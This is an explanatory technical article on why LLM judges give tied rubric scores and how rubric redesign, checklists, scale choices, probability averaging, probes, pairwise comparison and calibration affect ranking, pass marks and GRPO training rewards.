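Under Easton's first rubric, a post with a modest insight and a link earned an 8, and so did a post with an excellent insight and a link. Telling the judge to be strict doesn't change that. A strict judge can require stronger evidence that each post meets the description, but both posts have it. It might lower both to a 7, which ignores the rubric and keeps the tie. To lower only the modest post, it has to use a criterion that isn't in the rubric, such as the importance of the insight or the quality of the writing. It may well find a good one, since judges can detect differences that their scores don't reflect. But nothing in the prompt would keep it from using a different criterion for the next post.

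Specific instructions can also make a judge stricter without making it much more accurate. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges check answers against a key, their longest prompt gave worked examples and detailed rules, including that one critical error makes a whole answer wrong, but didn't ask for harshness. The share of mistakes that were wrongful approvals fell from 81.3% to 52.4%, with little change in accuracy. For a typical judge with about 21 mistakes in 600 verdicts, wrongful approvals would fall from roughly 17 to 11, while wrongful rejections would rise from 4 to 10. The judges already had the correct answers, so the rules mainly set how much error to tolerate. A new criterion improves discrimination only if it directs the judge to a difference that matters and that it wasn't already using.

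Training can do the same. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) studied how language models decide whether a situation calls for action. It made models more or less ready to act by training them to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activity had been altered. This moved the threshold in four models without significantly changing their sensitivity. Training on the correct decisions raised sensitivity and also moved the threshold. The task wasn't grading, but the contrast is relevant to judges because the models got better at telling cases apart when their training included information about which cases called for action.

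A stricter judge also wouldn't have helped Easton's agent, because the agent's scores were already too low for any upvote and lowering them further couldn't have produced one. Easton needed a rubric that described what made the best of the seventeen 8s better than the rest, so that the judge could score them higher.

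## Which changes to the rubric separate the scores?

Easton broke up his cluster by changing what an 8 required. Under the first rubric, an original insight needed only one concrete detail. Under the new one, a post needs two things to get an 8:

- a named concept, meaning that the post introduces a pattern, gap or principle and gives it a name that other readers could quote
- a concrete reference, such as a link, a specific number or a commit hash (the identifier of one saved change to a program's code)

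To score a 9, a post needs both a named concept and a reproducible artifact. A post with only one of these gets a 7, however well written it is. Easton also listed types of post that can't score above 7, including status reports with no new concept, news roundups without original analysis, and philosophical reflections that make no testable claim.

Two of his posts show the difference:

| Post | Old anchor for 8 | Named concept | Concrete reference | New score |
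| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "T-12h to v0.4 seal", a project status report | Met, since it cites commits | No | Yes | 7 |
| "Discriminator-without-guard", about a recurring software design fault | Met, since it has a name and commit hashes | Yes | Yes | 8 |

Easton gives the second-run scores of nine posts: five 8s, three 7s and a 6. If all nine scored 8 in the first run, 23 of their 36 tied pairs now have different scores. He doesn't give the other posts' new scores, so the new modal share is unknown.

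He also lowered the upvote threshold from 9 to 8. Without that change, none of the five posts that scored 8 would have earned an upvote. But under the old rubric, the lower threshold alone would have given upvotes to 17 of the 22 posts (77%), close to the rate of the older agent he wanted to improve on. Some of those posts scored below 8 under the new rubric, so they got no upvote.

The test was also easy, because Easton used the same posts to write the rubric and to try it out. He gives the "T-12h" post as his example of a status report that can't score above 7, so its drop to 7 is weak evidence of how the rubric would score new posts. He changed the anchors and added the list of capped types at the same time, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed.

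Easton considers the new scores correct, but nobody else scored the posts. The rubric may partly be separating posts that coin a phrase from posts that don't. An important finding without a catchy name gets a 7, and authors who want upvotes can easily invent names. The judge also may not have followed the rule strictly. It gave a post called "Credibility-Continuity Gap" an 8 for a named gap and a thought experiment, but thought experiments aren't on Easton's list of concrete references.

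### Counting yes/no answers

Easton's judge still returned a single number, but many developers now have the judge answer separate yes/no questions and use ordinary code to add up the answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians. Some rubrics also list faults that lose points separately from merits that earn them, so an analyst can tell a good answer that lost points for errors from one that never earned them.

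Suppose a rubric has five criteria, each worth one point, and an output meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a total of k is

P(k) = C(5, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k criteria from five. If p is ½, the six possible totals have probabilities of 1/32, 5/32, 10/32, 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32. The most common totals, 2 and 3, each have a share of 31%. Other assumptions give very different results:

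| Five criteria | Share of outputs with totals 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Modal share | Tied pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, each met half the time | 3%, 16%, 31%, 31%, 16%, 3% | 31% | 25% |
| Moderately correlated, each met half the time | 17% each | 17% | 17% |
| Fully correlated, each met half the time | 50%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Independent, each met 90% of the time | 0%, 0%, 1%, 7%, 33%, 59% | 59% | 46% |

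In the second row, outputs differ in quality. Each has its own probability of meeting a criterion, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the correlation between any two criteria 1/3. Some correlation helps separate the scores, because good outputs meet many criteria and bad ones meet few. Too much is harmful, because the five answers then just repeat one judgement. A wide spread alone doesn't show that the judge is measuring quality, since tossing five coins for each essay would produce the first row.

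Strong correlation can come from a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every answer. To avoid this, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gave its LLM judges one criterion at a time in the main runs. This takes more requests than presenting the whole rubric at once, but criteria that share a prompt can affect each other. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six judges score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, and varied the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended on its place in the list. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

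### Do checklists work?

An early test, *CheckEval* (2024), replaced ratings of qualities such as fluency with yes/no questions and used the share of yeses as the score. This raised the average agreement between judge models by 0.45. But judges can agree without separating outputs, for example if they all give every output an 8.

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, compared checklists with single scores more directly. They collected replies from 16 models to 1,000 real chat conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, and GPT-5.2 wrote about 13 yes/no criteria for each conversation. Three judges from different developers then graded the replies. In the single-score version, which follows an earlier benchmark, a judge reads a checklist for guidance but returns one score from 1 to 10. The researchers also tried a filtered version of the criteria, without those that seemed useless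 or unreliable:

| Method | Models ranked the same by the two judges that differed most | Average gap between neighbouring models | Gap between best and worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score | 7 of 16 | 2.24 | 33.5 |
| All criteria | 14 of 16 | 2.22 | 33.3 |
| Filtered criteria | 16 of 16 | 3.26 | 48.9 |

(The gaps are in points out of 100.)

Separate criteria made the judges' rankings much more alike but didn't move the models' scores any further apart. The gaps widened only after a filter removed 34.9% of the criteria. It removed criteria that every model passed or every model failed, those whose verdicts changed when the judge repeated the test, and those that the two best models failed and the worst one passed.

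Most of the widening in the gaps between models looks like a change of scale. If an examiner removes a question that every student got right, the ranking stays the same, but each remaining question is worth more. If all the models had done equally well on the criteria the filter removed, the gaps would have grown by 54%. They grew by 47%, so those criteria had contributed very little to the differences between models.

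The perfect agreement after filtering is partly a result of the method, because the researchers removed criteria that contradicted the models' ranking and then measured agreement on the same 16 models. The rise from 7 to 14 is more convincing because it came before any filtering. But the rankings are based on averages over about 1,000 conversations, and those averages can differ clearly even if many individual replies tie. Malaquias Junior and colleagues didn't compare the rankings with human judgements, so the three judges could all be making the same mistake.

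Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, did use human judgements, and their results are less encouraging. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six different ways, and eight judges used them to compare 885 pairs of replies and to score 250 single replies from 1 to 5. The researchers also tested using a checklist only where a judge's ten repeated verdicts disagreed. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type for pairs, and in none for single replies.

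Here the judge answered the checklist and then chose a final score itself, so it could answer the questions differently for two replies and still give both a 4. If code had counted the yeses to set the score, replies with different counts would have received different scores. The scoring test was also small, and the three human experts who supplied its reference scores agreed only modestly (correlations of 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones), so the test could easily have missed a small benefit.

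### Criteria that don't separate anything

A criterion that nearly every output meets is almost useless for ranking. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a Korean writing rubric with 5 points for a style that suits the genre. LLM-written essays got all 5 points in 70 of 72 ratings. At that pass rate, the criterion separates only about 5% of essay pairs, compared with about half for a criterion that half the essays meet. It may still be worth keeping, for example to catch the rare essay in the wrong style, but it won't separate the scores of good essays.

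Yes/no answers also hide how well an output meets a criterion. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cut-off. If every score's distance from the cut-off grew by 50%, no verdict would change, so it is impossible to tell from the verdicts whether outputs pass narrowly or easily. A third grade adds a second cut-off, which some scores would cross when stretched this way. Cole constructed 14 such stretches from one judge's scores for mathematics and science answers. All 14 were visible with three grades and none with two.

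Cole therefore recommends grading each criterion as fully met, partly met or not met, for 1, ½ or 0 points. With five independent criteria and three equally likely grades, there are 11 possible totals, and the most common total accounts for 21% of scores, compared with 31% for yes/no answers. The benefit disappears if the judge marks nearly everything "partly met". Cole's statistical model also did not fit the HealthBench data, so the argument is less secure for medical conversations.

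A checklist's questions can also be sensible but have little to do with what readers value. Many of the items that Furuhashi and colleagues tested correlated only weakly with the human scores, even though they overlapped with items that people had written for the same tasks. The researchers suspect that the human scores were inconsistent. Or the raters may have agreed with the items but cared more about something else. Either way, a criterion's plausibility is weak evidence that it will rank outputs correctly.

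### How many points should the scale have?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, published in January 2026, provides the main evidence for a 0–5 scale. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items on three scales. The items ranged from the similarity of two sentences to the quality of summaries. The researchers compared the average human score with the average LLM score using an intraclass correlation. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one group scores higher than the other or spreads its scores differently:

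| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Average difference, as a share of the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The advantage of 0–5 is small and doesn't hold everywhere. For chat replies from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, 0–10 came out best (0.570, compared with 0.517 for 0–5), though with only 25 items. The advantage of 0–5 also isn't evidence for having fewer levels, because raters could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5. The study measured agreement, which can improve without any change in the number of ties.

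*PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, chose a five-point rubric after trying rubrics with 5 to 10 points on 30 samples. Three judges were in exact agreement 40.0% of the time with five points and 34.5% with six. With so few samples, that difference could be chance, and judges are more likely to match anyway when they have fewer scores to choose from.

Finer scales did slightly better in the sentiment and toxicity tests by Vaugrante and Hagendorff. After conversion to a 1–7 scale, the average error was 0.44 points for judges that had used 0–1 or 0–100, and 0.55 for those that had used seven whole numbers. Part of this advantage comes from the reference, which was the average of at least ten human ratings. A judge limited to whole numbers can't match an average of 4.4.

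No single scale length is therefore best for every purpose. A longer scale lets a judge report differences it can already detect, as when Girrbach and colleagues' judges gave fewer replies tied scores on a ten-point scale than on a five-point one. But it doesn't help the judge detect new differences, and much of the added range can go unused if scores cluster on the judge's favourite numbers.

### New labels for the same levels

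Renaming a rubric level or moving it within the prompt adds no information about quality. If a judge followed the descriptions perfectly, two outputs that fit the same description would tie whatever the level was called. Real judges' scores do change when levels are renamed or moved, which suggests the scores depend on more than the descriptions.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the rubric's numbers so that 1 meant excellent, then converted the scores back (*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*). They also repeated the ordinary version for comparison, because judges can change their scores even when the prompt stays the same. On a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when it repeated the ordinary version, but only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and test set, reversal lowered agreement by more than 2 percentage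 points compared with repetition. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models was more sensitive to reversal than the smaller one on four of the five test sets.

Averaging the ordinary and reversed scores brought them slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, raising the Kendall correlation by at most 0.04. Averaging also breaks some ties, because the average of two whole numbers can end in a half, but it doubles the cost.

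Labels can also shift the whole set of scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from −3 to 3, even though it has the same seven levels as a scale from 1 to 7. This is probably because 0 suggests "neutral", which suits a harmless sentence, but on this scale it means moderately toxic. When Li and colleagues replaced digits with letters or Roman numerals, many individual scores changed, but the clusters mostly stayed where they were.

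The order of the levels has a similar effect. When Li and colleagues listed the levels from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, GPT-4o changed 24% of its scores on one collection and Qwen3-8B changed 46%. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, which the study didn't measure separately. GPT-4o's scores agreed slightly better with human scores in the new order, but the overall distribution hardly changed.

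Xu and colleagues tested whether judges favour a position in the rubric by using ten orderings of its five levels, with each level appearing twice in each position. A judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. The preference was usually weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine, so a yes/no format doesn't avoid the problem.

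Averaging over the ten orderings instead of using one fixed order changed which of four candidates ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias may not explain all of these changes, because four whole-number scores on a five-point scale often tie, and averaging can break those ties. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position preference, yet its top choice changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

### Reference answers, examples and longer prompts

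A reference answer gives the judge something to compare an output with. Li and colleagues found that a reference worth full marks changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores on one collection of human-scored replies, about twice as many as any change to the labels or the order did. The scores also became more accurate. With such a reference and a majority vote over three runs, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on one collection and from 0.55 to 0.63 on another.

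Reference answers that score below full marks are riskier. When the prompt included an answer labelled with a score from 1 to 4, several judges tended to give other replies a similar score. A developer who adds one typical answer scored 4 could therefore create a new cluster at 4.

Examples at both ends of the scale may be safer. Xu and colleagues found that two worked examples, one at each end, weakened position preferences by about a third, while telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. This fits the idea that a clearer standard helps judges more than another instruction about how to behave. Examples don't always work, though, as GPT-5 still overrated most of the worst clock drawings after seeing thirty examples.

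In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tests, the longest prompt described every level, set out scoring principles and steps, and gave more examples than the shorter ones. Compared with the shortest prompt, it cut the average error for toxicity from 0.68 to 0.50 points, but for sentiment only from 0.39 to 0.36. People disagree more about what counts as toxic, so the descriptions and examples probably gave the judges more new information about toxicity. Because the prompt combined several changes, the study can't show which of them helped. On the answer-checking task, more detail mainly made judges stricter, cutting the share of mistakes that were wrongful approvals by 28.9 percentage points.

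Easton suggests finding a new criterion by looking at outputs that share a score and asking what further requirement would split them. This is sensible, but almost any requirement will split a cluster, even one unrelated to quality. For example, requiring an even number of words would divide his 8s roughly in half. It would help to have people rank some of the tied outputs before anyone writes the new criterion, and then to test the criterion on outputs not used to design it.

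## What can be recovered after scoring, and which uses need it?

Rewriting a rubric means scoring everything again, and it isn't always necessary. Whether a cluster of 8s does harm depends on how the scores are used.

Ranking needs only the right order, so a judge that is two points too harsh on everything still picks the same winner. If the judge ties the best four answers, though, the choice among them is left to chance. A pass mark needs accurate scores near the mark. If essays pass at 6, a judge can give an 8 to everything that deserves a 7, 8 or 9 without changing which essays pass, but giving a 5 to essays that deserve a 6 wrongly fails them. Reinforcement learning needs score differences between answers to the same prompt, so bunching can stop it from working.

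### Rewards that teach nothing

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, a model writes several answers to one prompt and each answer gets a reward r. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which uses rubric scores directly as rewards, gives the usual formula for an answer's advantage, the number that sets how hard training pushes:

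A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here is what the formula gives for four groups of eight answers, ignoring ε except in the first row:

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight 8s | 0 | All 0 |
| Four 7.8s and four 8.2s | 0.2 | −1 and +1 |
| Four 7.99s and four 8.01s | 0.01 | −1 and +1 |
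| Seven 8s and one 9 | 0.33 | −0.38 and +2.65 |

The model learns nothing from a group of eight answers that all score 8, however much they differ in quality. If a judge gave an 8 to 90% of answers, independently of one another, 43% of groups would be all 8s. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups "silent". DAPO, a variant of GRPO, skips them, which avoids useless updates but doesn't recover the differences in quality that the scores missed.

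The difference between the 7.8s and 8.2s is useful for training if it is real. In the third row, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a gap of 0.02 points, which is probably noise, into the same advantages as a gap of 0.4. Whole-number scores carry the same risk, because if a judge mistakenly gives one answer a 9 and the other seven get 8s, that answer receives the largest advantage in the table.

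*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this by treating each reward as true quality plus noise. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a group and the noise has one of 0.2, noise makes up 80% of the variance. The division then gives this group as much weight as one whose answers differ widely in true quality. In the paper's experiments, leaving out the division improved results when rewards were fine-grained and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error of the training update has a lower bound that rises as reward variance falls.

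*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the reward for a recommended item was the share of people who had named it. An item named by one person in 40 could receive the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run with a Llama model became unstable after about 850 steps. Training a Qwen model with the same kind of reward went normally once the researchers added a length control, so the paper treats the failure as a worst case.

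Differences in the rewards also have to reflect what the training is meant to improve. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to write plans that a second, fixed model turned into code. When the reward depended only on whether the code passed its tests, the pair solved 52.3% of test problems. Adding a rubric-based score for the quality of the plan lowered this to 51.6%. Multiplying that score by how much the plan actually helped the second model raised it to 54.9%. The rubric score alone evidently rewarded some plans that read well but didn't help the second model.

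### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

Reporting the mean of a judge's score probabilities, instead of the likeliest score, is the cheapest way to turn a group of 8s into 7.8s and 8.2s. Girrbach and colleagues compared such means with ordinary scores from 1 to 10. They measured how often each method ordered a pair of replies correctly, breaking ties at random and averaging over ten test sets. They also had each method rank 22 models' replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and compared the rankings with GPT-5-mini's:

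| Judge | Pairs correct, ordinary score | Pairs correct, mean | Rank correlation, ordinary score | Rank correlation, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The method failed badly for Qwen3 14B, whose probabilities Girrbach and colleagues describe as poorly calibrated. A user could not have predicted this failure from the ordinary scores, so anyone who switches to means should first check them on some pairs with known answers.

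For the other three judges, the means correlated with reference ratings about as well as the ordinary scores did (0.59 to 0.64, compared with 0.59 to 0.63). This is consistent with the method mainly breaking ties, since small differences between outputs that previously had the same score hardly affect a correlation.

We can check that explanation against the results of Wang, Zhang and Choi. When GPT-4o scored replies without writing an explanation, using the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of labelled pairs, from 84.0% to 88.0%. Nearly all of this gain comes from the tied pairs mentioned earlier, which make up 17% of the total. Using the mean gave the right answer on 72% of them, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss, and this adds 3.7 points to overall accuracy. By the same calculation, tied pairs account for 6.7 points of Llama-3.1-8B's 7.1-point gain.

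The mean did better than the most likely score in 92 of their 120 comparisons. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) later found that means also usually agreed better with human rankings across 30 combinations of judge and test set. They also combined the full distributions of six small judges, using weights that depended on the output. This raised the rank correlation by an average of 0.04 over the best single judge across 16 test conditions.

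*TrustJudge* has the judge score on a 100-point scale and then takes the mean. The researchers counted conflicts between a judge's separate scores and its direct comparisons of the same replies. For Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. Some of this drop is automatic, because a tied score counts as a conflict whenever the comparison has a winner, and breaking ties at random would remove about half of those conflicts. A training experiment is better evidence that the extra detail is useful. Two small models were trained on preferences based either on ordinary five-point scores or on 100-point means. Training on the means raised win rates by 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points relative to the five-point scores, after a correction for length.

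Some commercial services don't reveal the probabilities. Averaging repeated scores is an expensive substitute. In the earlier example, two outputs had the same likeliest score, 8, but means of 7.8 and 8.2. Comparing single scores puts the better output ahead only 45% of the time, while comparing averages of 16 scores does so about 96% of the time. The scores must be sampled randomly, because at temperature 0 a judge mostly repeats its likeliest score, and both outputs would average about 8.

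### Reading the judge's internal state

Before a model computes its output probabilities, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict quality from these numbers. The simplest probe is a weighted sum, so it can give different values to two outputs that the judge scored 8.

Girrbach and colleagues' probes helped with Qwen3 14B, the judge whose probabilities had failed. The probes ordered 78% of pairs correctly, compared with 74% for ordinary scores and 64% for means. For Phi-4, they did about as well as means. The training labels can be easy to produce. One version treated replies from strong models as good and replies from weak models as bad. But probes trained this way did worse than ordinary scores at ranking the 22 replies, with correlations of 0.37 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Phi-4. Probes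 trained on the same collection that supplied the test prompts reached 0.46 and 0.43, so some of their success may not carry over to other kinds of text.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports a much larger gain on LLMBar's pairs of replies in which the more polished one is worse. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people on only 45.6% of these pairs, while probes on the same judges reached 84.6%. But always picking the shorter reply would have reached 79.9%, so a probe could do well just by learning about length. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position, formatting and similar features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

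That is good evidence that judges can represent differences in quality that their verdicts don't show, but it is less clear whether probes help with rubric scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram also tried two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, and the probes did no better than the reported scores. They argue that probes help when the error enters at the last step, for example because a judge favours longer answers, and that such errors are less likely when a judge scores one answer at a time. Each task had only 80 human-scored answers, so the test could have missed a modest gain. It also measured correlation, which barely improved when Girrbach and colleagues tested means, even where many ties disappeared.

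Probes also have practical drawbacks. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) lists the main ones: the user needs access to the judge's activations and a set of labelled examples, and may have to retrain the probe whenever the judge changes. The need for activations rules out most commercial models.

### Asking which is better

Direct comparison doesn't require access to probabilities or activations. GPT-5 could usually pick the better of two replies it had scored equally, so direct comparison is probably the simplest way to break a few ties at the top of a ranking.

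The number of requests needed for pairwise comparison grows quickly with the number of outputs. Judges often favour the answer that comes first or the one that comes last, so evaluators usually ask about each pair twice, with the order swapped. Comparing every pair among n outputs then takes n(n − 1) requests. Eight answers need 56 requests, instead of 8 to score each one separately, and Easton's 22 posts would have needed 462.

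A judge can also give opposite verdicts in the two orders. Calling such a pair a tie discards information, because the judge may have assigned a much higher probability to one verdict than to the other. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that Llama-3.1-8B was right on 56.7% of RewardBench pairs when they combined its two verdicts, but on 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from both orders before picking a verdict.

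Pairwise comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can also call A and B equal and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. *TrustJudge* counts both as contradictions. With the usual swapped-order method, contradictions appeared in 24.3% of groups of five replies judged by GPT-4o and 15.2% of those judged by Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the probabilities from both orders cut these rates to 6.0% and 4.4%. Most contradictions involved ties, and those aren't necessarily irrational. If A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, a judge may miss both of those gaps but notice the larger one between A and C.

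Whether comparing replies works better than scoring them also depends on the judge. GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of RewardBench pairs when it compared the replies and 88.0% when mean scores were used. Llama-3.1-8B did better with mean scores (79.3%) than with any method that showed it both replies (76.8% at best). Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of the second reply.

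A strong judge can save requests by ranking a whole list at once. On MT-Bench, with six replies to each prompt, GPT-4o's rankings ordered 86.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 83.2% for its mean scores. Each ranking took one request, whereas comparing every pair in both orders would have taken 30. But ranking the whole list at once was more sensitive to the order in which the replies appeared than the other ranking methods the researchers tried.

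None of this helps with a pass mark, since the better of two essays may still be bad. A judge could compare each essay with one that people consider just good enough to pass, but the result would depend heavily on which essay was chosen.

### Correcting scores with a calibration set

For a pass mark, the natural remedy is a calibration set. Sunkavalli used one to test three corrections on the Brazilian essays. A simple offset adds the same number of points to every score. A linear fit also stretches or squeezes the scale. Distribution matching gives the judge's scores the same distribution as the human ones, so that its top tenth of essays gets the scores of the humans' top tenth, and so on. With a calibration set of 100 essays, these were the typical (root-mean-square) errors on other essays, averaged over the twelve judges:

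| Correction | Error, out of 1,000 points |
| --- | --- |
| None | 191 |
| Offset | 160 |
| Linear fit | 154 |
| Distribution matching | 178 |

An offset based on just ten essays cut the error to 167, which was most of the improvement. The gap between the offset and the linear fit is too small to be sure it is real.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of distribution matching to overfitting, in which the method fits chance patterns in the calibration set. But matching would do badly even with unlimited data. If s is the standard deviation of the human scores and r is their correlation with the judge's scores, the best-fitting straight line leaves an error of s√(1 − r²). Stretching the judge's scores until they vary as much as the human scores, as matching does, leaves an error of s√(2(1 − r)). In this data, s is about 180 points and r averages about 0.515, so the formulas give errors of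 154 and 177 points, almost exactly what the audit found.

The best line has a lower error because it compresses the scores. Their standard deviation is r × s, or about 93 points, roughly half that of the human scores. An uncertain judge's scores shrink toward the average in the same way. Anyone who wants scores with a human-looking spread therefore has to accept larger errors than the best line gives.

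With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After its scores were corrected with an offset based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. This was a big improvement, but 26% of essays were still on the wrong side of the mark. Some of these may be the human grader's mistakes, because the human scores also contain errors. The linear fit gave the same result.

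A correction also goes out of date when the judge changes. A new offset based on 100 essays removes the 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on average, with a typical error of about 7 points. To check whether a new version's scores have shifted, a user can score the same 20 essays with both versions. In the audit, this check detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

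Correcting scores with an offset or a linear fit doesn't help reinforcement learning with GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward or stretching the scale leaves every advantage unchanged.

### Why two 8s stay equal

Applying a formula f to the reported scores cannot separate two outputs that received the same score. If both received an 8, both get f(8), however complicated the formula and however large the calibration set. Separating them requires other information about the outputs, such as the judge's probabilities, its activations or a direct comparison.

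When a judge scores with a checklist, its verdicts on the individual criteria may be enough to separate tied outputs. Suppose two outputs each meet three of five criteria, but not the same three. Their totals are equal, so no formula applied to the totals can separate them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) instead weights each criterion by how well it distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. If the individual verdicts were saved, the two outputs can then get different rewards without another request to the judge.

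Forcing the scores onto a curve, for example by giving a tenth of outputs a 10 and a fifth a 9, can't recover distinctions that the judge's scores don't contain. In the worked example, Judge A gave seven of the ten outputs an 8. To spread those seven over the scale, a developer has to order them, and A's scores provide no basis for doing so. If the developer orders them at random, the standard deviation can match that of the human scores exactly, but any two of the seven will be in the right order only half the time on average. A user would then see different scores, such as a 6 and a 9, for outputs that Judge A scored the same.

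Grading on a curve also discards information about the batch's overall quality, so one of ten terrible essays still gets a 10. Telling the judge to use the whole scale can cause the same problem, unless the judge can detect differences that its original scores didn't show.
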